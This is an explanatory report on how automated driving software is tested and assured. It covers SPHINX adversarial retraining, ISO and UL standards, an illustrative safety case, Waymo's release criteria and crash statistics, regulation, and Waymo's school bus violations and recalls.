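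SPHINX diagnoses the failure before choosing the new training scenarios. For every frame, it measures which parts of the image influenced the driving network, whether those parts matter for driving, how uncertain the network's command was, and how abruptly the command changed. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, reviews the most suspicious stretches and describes the fault, for example that the car reacted too late to an oncoming vehicle. A language model then plans new scenarios that provoke the same fault. SPHINX checks that these scenarios are physically possible and follow traffic rules, adds them to the original training data, and retrains the network. It can then diagnose the retrained network again.

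Do and colleagues compared SPHINX with two earlier methods, ChatScene and LLM-Attacker. These also use language models to write scenarios but do not examine the driver's internal workings. The table gives the share of dangerous scenarios that each driver completed without an infraction. The scenarios covered cut-ins, sudden braking, parked cars pulling out, intersection conflicts and wrong-way drivers.

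| Extra training scenarios | DAVE-2 | TransFuser | TCP | RAP-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 31% | 37% | 31% |
| ChatScene | 42% | 50% | 54% | 53% |
| LLM-Attacker | 58% | 65% | 70% | 68% |
| SPHINX | 86% | 88% | 93% | 92% |

The gains are large, but the test combined scenarios from all three methods, and a driver trained on SPHINX scenarios had an advantage on SPHINX's share. Suppose each method supplied a third of the test. Even if DAVE-2 went from 0% to 100% on SPHINX's share, it would still have gone from 33% to 79% on the rest. So if the shares were roughly equal, at least some of the improvement carried over to scenarios from the other methods. All the scenarios were of the same five kinds, however, so the test gives no evidence about unfamiliar kinds of danger.

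The comparison also leaves out ordinary driving. After retraining, the network in the wrong-way case released the throttle and applied the brakes at about 40% while the other vehicle was still approaching. This is the right response to a wrong-way driver, but a network that had merely learned to brake more readily would do the same, and it would also brake for harmless traffic and risk being hit from behind. To measure such side effects, Do and colleagues would have to run the old and new versions on routes without staged hazards and compare infractions, hard braking and journey times.

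The risk grows when search and retraining alternate many times, which researchers call closed-loop adversarial training. The search looks for scenarios that the current driver handles worst, the driver trains on them, and the search adapts to the retrained driver. Do and colleagues list several ways this can go wrong. The search may exploit a flaw in the simulator, so that the driver trains on situations that can't occur, or it may keep returning one narrow kind of scenario. If the driver is weak, almost every scenario defeats it, and the results give little guidance on what to teach next. SPHINX's diagnosis and feasibility checks address some of these problems, but the success rates above do not show whether repeated rounds would make a driver better at dangerous scenarios and worse at everything else.

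## How automated driving is assured

After fixing the cause of every collision its searches found, a developer must still decide whether its automated driving software is safe enough to carry the public. Aircraft makers build the collision avoidance system ACAS X to a shared design that regulators accept before it flies. Each automated driving company has its own design, so the standards for driving mostly specify what a company must examine and let it choose the tests and the criteria for passing them.

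### What each standard covers

Six documents cover different parts of the problem. The table shows how each applies to the same hazard, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car.

| Document | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | What happens when hardware or software breaks down? | The front camera fails as the pedestrian appears |
| ISO 21448 | Can the car cause harm while everything works as designed? | The software does not allow for someone behind the parked car |
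| ISO 34502 | Which situations should testers choose, and what counts as good enough? | Ranges for the car's speed, the walking speed and the gap |
| ISO/TS 5083 | How should a company design and check the whole automated driving system? | Which component has to slow the car, and what happens if it doesn't |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Are the AI components and their training data fit for the task? | Whether the training images include enough half-hidden children |
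| UL 4600 | Does the complete argument for safety hold together? | The safety case in the next part of this section |

ISO 26262 grades each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises, and whether a driver could keep control. In a driverless car nobody can take over, so the third factor can't lower the grade, and the vehicle itself has to provide the backup.

Most of the failures that searches find fall under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, no part had broken when openpilot accelerated into a car in strong sunlight. The standard classifies situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. A search can make an unknown hazard known, and a repair can then make the situation harmless, but nobody can count the unknown hazards that remain.

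According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), ISO 34502 describes two ways to set a safety target. A company can limit how often the car behaves dangerously, or require it to prevent any accident that a model of a competent and careful driver would prevent. The limit controls the total risk, and the comparison with the driver model stops a good average from hiding a bad result in one kind of situation.

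UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It also requires an independent assessment of that argument, but does not set a minimum level of driving performance. None of the six documents requires adversarial state search, though a company could use it to meet several of them.

### A safety case for one hazard

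Suppose a company wants to run driverless cars on residential streets with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour (11.2 metres per second). All the test results in this example are invented.

The claim is that the car will hit a person who emerges from behind a parked vehicle at more than 25 km/h less than once in 10 million miles. The argument starts from the distance the car needs to stop from speed v, if it detects the person within 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared:

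stopping distance = 0.3v + v²/(2 × 7)

At the speed limit, the car needs 12.3 metres to stop. If a person appears 8 metres ahead, the car hits them at 28 km/h. The company therefore makes the car slow to 25 km/h wherever a parked vehicle could hide someone close to its path. At that speed it stops in 5.5 metres, and it cannot exceed the limit in the claim however late the person appears. The claim can fail only if the car does not recognise a hiding place, or if its brakes or sensors fail.

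| Evidence | Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure search, 20,000 simulated runs | 15 collisions above 25 km/h, all with a person between two closely parked vans; none in a new search after the repair | The software had this fault, and the repair worked in the runs tried | The collision rate, and whether other faults exist |
| Random simulation, 60,000 pedestrians drawn from road data | No collision above 25 km/h | Fewer than one such collision per 20,000 pedestrians | Anything the simulator or the road data gets wrong |
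| Test track, 60 runs with a dummy | Detection within 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 m/s² every time | The two figures in the formula | Rare faults, since 60 clean runs allow a failure rate of up to 5% |
| Supervised driving, 2 million miles | 4,000 pedestrians emerged, one per 500 miles | How often the hazard arises | The claim itself, which would take 30 million clean miles to show directly |

Multiplying the second and fourth rows, 1/20,000 collisions per pedestrian and 1/500 pedestrians per mile, gives a rate of one collision per 10 million miles. The calculation excludes the failure search because the rule of three does not apply to a directed search.

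The company uses the search earlier, to look for flaws in the argument. It had assumed that the car recognises hiding places, but the search found a street where the car did not. The 60,000 random runs might never have included two vans parked that close together. After the repair, the 15 collisions become regression tests for every later release.

Several doubts remain. On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 metres per second squared, a car travelling at the speed limit needs 19 metres to stop, so it has to check further ahead for places where someone could be hidden. The simulator may show half-hidden children too clearly. The car's reduced limit of 25 km/h also needs to be justified, because a person who appears 3 metres ahead of the slowed car is hit at 21 km/h, which can still badly injure a child.

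The company should therefore decide before release what evidence would show the claim to be false. Collisions are too rare to test it quickly. Even if the claim is true, the fleet has a 10% chance of at least one collision in its first million miles, but only a 0.5% chance of two. The company can check its assumptions much sooner, because the fleet would meet about 2,000 emerging pedestrians in the same million miles. Its logs would soon show slow detection, or a car passing parked vans at full speed. If pedestrians in a new city emerge once every 100 miles, the evidence supports a bound of only one collision in 2 million miles, and the claim no longer holds there.

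### How Waymo decides to release software

Waymo has published more than most companies about how it decides whether a whole driving system is ready for release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each candidate release. The industry's standards define safety as "absence of unreasonable risk".

Some criteria concern engineering, such as hazard analysis, cybersecurity, and whether each requirement has passed its checks. Others concern driving, including compliance with road rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and how often the car stops where it blocks traffic. To predict the collision rate, staff combine real collisions and near misses with simulations of what would otherwise have happened. They compare the predicted rate at each level of severity with a human benchmark and with earlier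 releases.

A failure search would fit best under the criterion for high-severity risks. That criterion covers foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury and how fast staff are discovering new ones. If searches of equal size find 20 new kinds of dangerous situation in one release and two in the next, the list may be nearly complete, or the search may have stopped exploring. The drop is stronger evidence that the list is nearly complete if a different search method gives the same result.

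Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets. They argue that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure, and that nobody can yet combine every source of risk into one figure. Waymo's managers therefore weigh the criteria together. The company's safety case documents the release process and covers whether that process would keep an unsafe version off the road. An outsider can judge whether the criteria are sensible, but not how narrowly a given release passed.

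### Simulated tests against an attentive driver

One of the twelve criteria is collision avoidance testing, which Kusano and colleagues describe in detail. It covers situations in which another road user does something surprising, and compares the software with the NIEON model ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). The model represents a sober driver who is always looking at the danger, which no real person does all the time.

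1. Engineers build scenarios from crash databases, recordings of ordinary driving, the planned service area and Waymo's own road tests.
2. They check that the scenarios can tell a good driver from a poor one. They run the model with several response times and apply a statistical test to its collision rates. If a group of scenarios gives similar rates for fast and slow responses, they add more scenarios to it.
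3. They run the new software in simulation, mostly on sensor data recorded on a test track. They can move the other vehicles in the recording to make the conflict more urgent, so the people who made the recording never had to come close to crashing.
4. They count collisions and serious injury events. The second is any collision where the estimated chance of a serious injury reaches 5% between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.
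5. The software passes if it does at least as well as the model on both counts, in each group of scenarios and in the totals for vehicles and for vulnerable road users.

The model's response time is an intercept plus a slope times the "ramp-up time", the time the surprising event takes to become obvious. Waymo uses a smaller intercept for pedestrians and cyclists, so the model reacts faster to them and is harder to match. Engineers also simulate the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keep the best of the three outcomes, which gives it an advantage over any human driver, who has to choose one.

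The test leaves out equipment failures and crashes in which the car stops to avoid one vehicle and is then hit by another. It does not weight scenarios by how often they occur, so a pass does not give a crash rate. It is also not a search for failures. Kusano and colleagues prioritize broad coverage over exhaustive testing, and leave finding unforeseen dangers through "exhaustive or adaptive scenario generation" to other work, such as simulated deployments and hazard analysis. Waymo also chose the model, the intercepts and the scenarios itself.

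Waymo tested the model on reconstructions of real fatal crashes, where it prevented 84% of the serious injury risk for the driver who had to respond. On its public data page, Waymo reports that its software, in simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. The 84% measures injury risk and the 82% measures crashes avoided, so they do not show whether the model or the software is better. A car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights would never start many of those crashes, so the software's perfect score in that role is less impressive than it sounds.

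### Crash rates on the road

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, enough to compare injury rates directly. The company publishes its own comparison with human drivers in the same cities, excluding freeways, but shows confidence intervals only in charts. The intervals given here are calculated from the number of crashes, with the human benchmark treated as exact.

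| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |

The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where 58 were expected. Nearly half of the crashes in the last row are front-to-rear collisions, for which the reduction is only 48%, compared with 96% at intersections.

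Such comparisons can easily confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi fleet's crash rate counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so it should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would overstate the fleet's crash rate relative to human drivers by about 70%.

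The most important outside check comes from researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Companies must report much more minor collisions than human drivers do, so the researchers read every crash narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found that 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes might have met that standard. The rate of such crashes was 68% lower than for human drivers (interval 60% to 75%), and the rate of crashes with non-fatal injuries was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

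The estimated safety benefit depends on which crashes are judged reportable to police. Teoh and colleagues call their method conservative, partly because police were involved in only 68% of the crashes they judged reportable. But police were also involved in 16% of those judged not reportable, a much larger group. Applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, these percentages imply about 83 crashes with police involvement, more than the 64 they counted. Using the higher figure, the crash rate would be 59% lower than the human rate, which is still a large benefit. However, police may also attend a minor robotaxi crash because it is unusual.

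The two studies differ most on Austin, where IIHS counted only two Waymo crashes, but they also differ widely on San Francisco. IIHS found a 35% lower crash rate there (interval 4% to 58%), while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be the reason. The human injury rates suggest another explanation. Waymo raises its benchmark because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the last column adjusts the IIHS figures the same way.

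| City | Waymo's benchmark, injury crashes per million miles | IIHS human rate | IIHS rate with the same correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 1.87 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction accounts for the whole difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times as high. IIHS used the entire urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's choice is closer to like-for-like, so the 35% probably understates the benefit. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

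Comparisons based on insurance claims do not rely on police reports. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), covered 25.3 million miles. It found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

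### Criticism of the comparisons

About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses federal reports from all operators to estimate how much this matters. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the crashes with human drivers. When the driverless car was occupied, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. This correction is rough, because occupied trips may differ from empty ones in other ways. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

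Jang's study does not need mileage data, so it can include companies that do not publish any, but it can only compare the mix of crashes. Single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car was hit about eight times as often as it hit the vehicle ahead. A language model classified the crashes from the operators' narratives, and its classifications tended to reflect the operators' point of view. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 cases, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang therefore used the contact data for the rear-end result.

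Streetsblog USA objects to using human drivers as the benchmark, calling them a "way too low" bar. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues agree that a crash rate below this average does not make a system "safe", but they defend the benchmark because it reflects how people actually drive and is quick and easy to use. Comparing automated systems with sober, attentive drivers would require knowing how many miles those drivers travel, which no public source records.

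*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* criticises decisions based on net risk, the total harm compared with human driving. A fleet could reduce total harm while increasing the risk to one group. In the IIHS data, the rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this is based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's later figures show 86% fewer crashes with injured cyclists, so the concern has not been borne out for this group, though the overall crash rate alone could not have shown that.

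The crash rates that Waymo and IIHS calculated both depend on Waymo's own mileage figures and the crash reports it files. Both rates also combine results from several years of software versions, so they are weak evidence about the newest version. They don't cover other companies' vehicles.

### Why deaths are still uncertain

The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but this is weak evidence. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million. At that rate, there would be about a one in three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance.

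Over 271.3 million miles, about six deaths would be expected at the human benchmark rate. That distance is also almost the 273 million miles without a death needed, by the rule of three, to show a death rate below the national one. But Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a significant result, and its published figures combine deaths with serious injuries, for a total of only about three crashes. If one of those crashes was fatal, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number would be 0.03 to 5.6, with its upper end just below six. If all three were fatal, the interval would be 0.6 to 8.8, and the fleet could be no better than human drivers. The benchmark is also uncertain, because Waymo drives on slower streets than the average driver, and deaths are rarer there.

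### Release without approval in the United States

US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment and crash protection. A company does not need federal approval of its driving software before releasing it, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts mainly after release.

Since 2021, a standing order has required companies to report crashes that happen while automation is engaged or within 30 seconds after it disengages. A June 2025 amendment raised the amount of property damage that triggers a report, bringing it closer to the threshold for police reports. Companies do not have to report their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for most of them.

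Crash reports and complaints can lead NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation and then a fuller engineering analysis. If the agency concludes that a defect creates an unreasonable risk, it can seek a recall and, if the company refuses, order one. Most companies recall the vehicles before they are ordered to. Once a manufacturer decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, it must tell the agency within five working days and fix the defect free of charge. For driving software, the fix is usually an update, as it was when Waymo recalled its robotaxis because of how they behaved around stopped school buses. The same duties apply to a failure found by a search, even before anyone is hurt, if the company concludes that it is a safety defect.

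States control access to their roads. In California, one agency issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public deployment, and another licenses paid rides. Arizona requires much less. A state can act faster than the recall process. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and California suspended the company's permits within weeks. NHTSA later reached a settlement with Cruise over the company's failure to report the crash fully.

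### Approval before use elsewhere

The EU requires fully automated vehicles to be approved before they are used on the road. Under Regulation 2022/1426, national authorities grant approval after examining the manufacturer's safety management and evidence from simulation, track and road tests. The tests must cover a set of traffic scenarios, and the manufacturer must add others that suit the place where the vehicle will be used. As adopted, the regulation allowed only small production runs.

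Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a national authorisation scheme. The government must write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. A company takes legal responsibility for each authorised vehicle, and withholding safety information can be a crime. Secondary rules determine much of the detail, including the evidence a company must supply. The government has aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

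China approves particular vehicle models and operators through a national pilot programme that began in November 2023, and cities issue further permits. Applicants must pass product tests and a safety assessment before they can use public roads.

A United Nations regulation would bring many national systems closer together. The UN's vehicle forum voted for it on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as based on a safety case and an audited safety management system. According to UN News (2026), a vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver and record safety data, and manufacturers must supply evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials.

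The regulation is not yet in force, although UN News expected it to be within about a month. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, Regulation No. 185 will take effect around 30 January 2027. It falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise each other's approvals. The US and China are not parties, so the forum adopted a parallel global technical regulation for them, which both countries helped to lead, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The global regulation has no effect on manufacturers until a country writes it into national law.

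| Regime | Decision before driverless use | Scenario-based tests | Adversarial search |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal | The manufacturer certifies itself | Not required for driving software | Not required |
| California | State permits | Left to the company | Not required |
| EU | Approval by a national authority | Required | Not required |
| UK | Authorisation under the 2024 Act | Depends on secondary rules | Not named in the Act |
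| China | Approval within the pilot programme | Part of product testing | Not a stated condition |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approval by a national authority | Simulation, track and road tests | Left to the manufacturer's safety case |

An approval authority could ask a manufacturer for the failures its searches found, the repairs it made, and the results of a repeat search by a team that did not write the software. The authority could also commission its own search, much as the FAA gave prototypes of ACAS X to outside testers. Outside testers of a car would need the complete driving software and a simulator that reproduces the car's sensors, and manufacturers guard both closely.

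## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

Between October 2025 and November 2026, federal agencies opened several inquiries into Waymo's robotaxis, most of them about cars that drove past stopped school buses. None of the published school bus incidents ended in a collision, so a search that counts only collisions as failures would have missed them all.

### From Atlanta to the recall

A US school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm from its left side while children get on or off. Every state requires drivers to stop for these signals, and Texas also makes it an offence to drive on before they end.

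On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, passing near children who were getting off and then passing the extended stop arm. A television station broadcast a video of the incident, and NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

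Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By 20 November the district had recorded 19 violations since August in which Waymo cars illegally passed school buses. It demanded that Waymo stop operating during the hours when children travel to and from school, but Waymo refused. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported six violations in Atlanta since May.

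Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. Waymo says the feature caused this behaviour only after a new release, widely deployed in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' actions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as an obstacle to that bus or to another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

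Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and the company installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. The recall put the defect on record but led to no further changes to the cars, because they all had the correction already.

This explanation doesn't account for all of the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by 20 November. So at least seven had another cause, or Waymo had not traced them to this fault. The earliest cases in both cities also came before the new release was in wide use. The November update included other improvements to how the cars behave around school buses, but the filing does not describe them.

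### Violations after the update

Five of Austin's 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo told the district about the update, but some of the cars involved may not have received it yet. The violation on 1 December is clearer evidence that the problem remained. In FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* (2025), the district's police chief says the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute before the Waymo car passed it.

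In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two cars. More violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026). On 19 December, a car slowed but did not fully stop while an adult and a child were crossing the street in front of it. By mid-January, Austin had counted 24 violations. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, gives 23 for Austin and nine for Atlanta.

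Austin's count therefore rose by 19 in about three months and then by about five in the next two, which included the winter holidays. The monthly rate fell from about six to two or three, which supports both Waymo's claim of "material improvement" and the district's complaint that the update had not solved the problem. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were so few cases and there is no public record of how many stopped buses the cars encountered.

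Waymo also said that its updated cars did better around school buses than human drivers. Austin issued more than 7,000 violations that school year, about 0.3% of them to Waymo, but a fair comparison requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many its cars had encountered.

Austin's police pointed out that about 98% of drivers who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. A fleet encounters far more buses than any one driver, so it could get more violations even if it drove better than that driver. But a fined driver can take more care afterward, whereas every car in a fleet can repeat a software fault until the company corrects it.

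### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the 2025 remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. The query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it does not mean that NHTSA has found the remedy inadequate.

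According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), outsiders can't check NHTSA's claim that most incidents came after the software update, because the agency keeps the total confidential. Most of the violations that Austin and Atlanta had counted by late January came before the update was complete. NHTSA must therefore have included incidents missing from those counts, or excluded some that the cities counted. The period after the update is also much longer, so it could contain most of the incidents even if the rate had fallen.

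Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was still looking into a violation in Austin on 25 March. If Waymo's statement is correct, it is good evidence of improvement, because at the winter rate Austin's cameras would have recorded about ten more violations in the school months since March. But a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation, as happened in the first event that Waymo traced to the fault. Waymo's statement also doesn't answer NHTSA's question, because the November 2025 update may have been inadequate and later changes may have fixed the problem.

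### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

In the violation of 12 January 2026, the car first did the right thing. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) sets out what happened:

1. At about 7:55 in the morning, a westbound bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. The street has five lanes and no divider.
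2. An empty Waymo car, heading east, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
3. Three other cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
4. The stopped Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another car passed the bus, this time heading east, and the agent answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the car behind it followed.

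A remote assistance agent gives a driverless car information or advice. Here, both the car and the agent failed. The car's software prompted the agent to confirm signals that were plainly on, and it accepted the wrong answer. The car would presumably have waited if the agent had answered "Yes", but the software would not have needed an answer if it had recognised the signals itself. The NTSB's preliminary findings do not give a probable cause or describe what the agent could see.

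A search over the driving policy alone would miss this event. In a simulator without a remote assistant, or with one who always answers correctly, the car would probably stop and wait. Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted by Blad, said the fleet meets thousands of school buses a week. Suppose it meets 5,000, the cars ask for help with one in 100, and the agent wrongly answers "No" to one in 50 of those requests. One encounter in 5,000 would then end in a violation, or about one a week, even if the driving policy passed every test by itself.

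NHTSA's information request covers any hardware, software or data "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to the automated driving. The agency also asks Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance.

### What a search would have needed

Waymo says in its recall filing that the November update passed validation, but does not describe the tests. The analysis below is therefore based on the published incidents, and Waymo may have tested some or all of what it discusses.

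The simulator would need a school bus with working signals, and the search would need to vary the angle from which the car sees them. In Atlanta the car came from the right, so the bus may have hidden the stop arm on its left side. In Austin the car faced the bus from across the road. The make of bus, the pattern of its lights and the daylight could also matter. Waymo and the Austin district collected data on "various light patterns and conditions" during their joint test.

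The requirement must cover staying stopped as well as stopping:

at every moment, if the bus's signals are on, the car must not be passing the bus

The Atlanta car and the Austin car of 12 January would both have satisfied a rule that only required them to stop. The simulation also has to continue until the signals go off. A ten-second run, like those in the openpilot tests, could end while the car was still waiting for an answer from the agent. A long wait must not count as a failure, so a tester using DriveFuzz's rule against standing still without a reason would have to define an active school bus as a reason. Otherwise the search would favor cars that don't wait long enough, which is the behavior that Waymo's feature for priority vehicles produced.

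The search would have to count any violation as a failure, whether or not anyone is hit. NHTSA's information request lists the relevant behaviours, such as passing a bus that is loading children or has its stop arm out. A program could check for most of these in a simulator, much as VioHawk turns a red light into a forbidden area. Miss distance would be a poor guide for the search, because a car can illegally pass a bus on an empty street without coming close to anyone. For runs without a violation, a better score might be the highest speed the planner evaluated while the bus's signals were on, because a car that nearly set off is closer to failure than one whose plans all kept it stopped.

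The search would also need to treat the agent's answer as a disturbance and take its probability from records of past answers. It could vary how long the answer takes and whether other drivers pass the bus illegally, as four did on 12 January before the Waymo car moved. The NTSB does not say whether those drivers influenced the car or the agent.

Once a simulator includes all this, random sampling may be enough to find the failures. Before the update, Austin's cameras recorded about 1.5 Waymo violations a week. If the whole fleet met 5,000 stopped buses a week, that is at least one violation in about 3,300 encounters, so 10,000 random encounters would produce about three. The harder task is to include the bus, the law and the remote assistant in the test, whereas rarity was the main difficulty with the near mid-air collisions described earlier.

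### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane. She crossed quickly between that car and the SUV in front of it, into the path of the Waymo car, which was travelling at 17 miles an hour. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its right headlight, when she had almost crossed its path. She had minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital.

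Collision searches already model this kind of crash. The tester can describe it with a few numbers, including the speeds of the car and the child and the distance at which she appears, and the failure is physical contact. Waymo had to report the crash to NHTSA, whereas a media report prompted the agency's school bus inquiry. Passing a bus without hitting anyone is not a crash, so it doesn't affect the crash rates that Waymo cited in its replies about school buses.

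Waymo says that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 miles an hour before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. At 6 miles an hour, a car has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14. If both braked at 7 metres per second squared, the car started braking about 0.3 seconds earlier than the modelled driver would have.

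However, the comparison is about the reaction and appears to take the approach speed as given. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

Under constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. That difference is 17² − 6² = 253 for slowing from 17 to 6 miles an hour, but only 15² = 225 for stopping from 15. A car travelling at 15 that began braking at the same place and just as hard would have stopped before reaching the child. The car may have reacted better than a person would have and still have been going too fast for the street. Whether the collision counts as avoidable depends on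 whether the tester judges the car from the moment the child appears or from its approach to the school.

### Closed roadworks and flooded roads

Waymo issued another recall in 2026 because its cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. According to NHTSA's notice, the remedy was still in development, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving in the meantime. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, reports at least 13 such entries in five weeks, first in Phoenix and then in the San Francisco Bay Area.

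Albeu (2026), an Albanian news site, reported that California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 because of these entries. This is a single second-hand report, so the claim is unconfirmed.

In both the roadworks failures and the school bus violations, temporary signals changed where the car was allowed to go, and the car could break the rule without hitting anything. A search for collisions might miss a car entering an empty closed lane, just as it would miss an illegal pass with no child in the way. The causes may differ, though. Waymo's cars often slowed or stopped for a school bus before driving on. The planned remedy for the roadworks failures includes detecting when the car is in a construction zone, which suggests that recognition was part of the problem there. The notice does not mention remote assistance.

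In a third recall, NHTSA (2026) warns that on faster roads the software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. This is closer to the school bus pattern, in which the cars also began to respond correctly and then continued. Waymo limited where and when its cars could drive while it worked on a remedy, as it did for the roadworks.

In Austin, Waymo refused the school district's request for a similar restriction. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating when there is proof that its cars are breaking traffic law. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.
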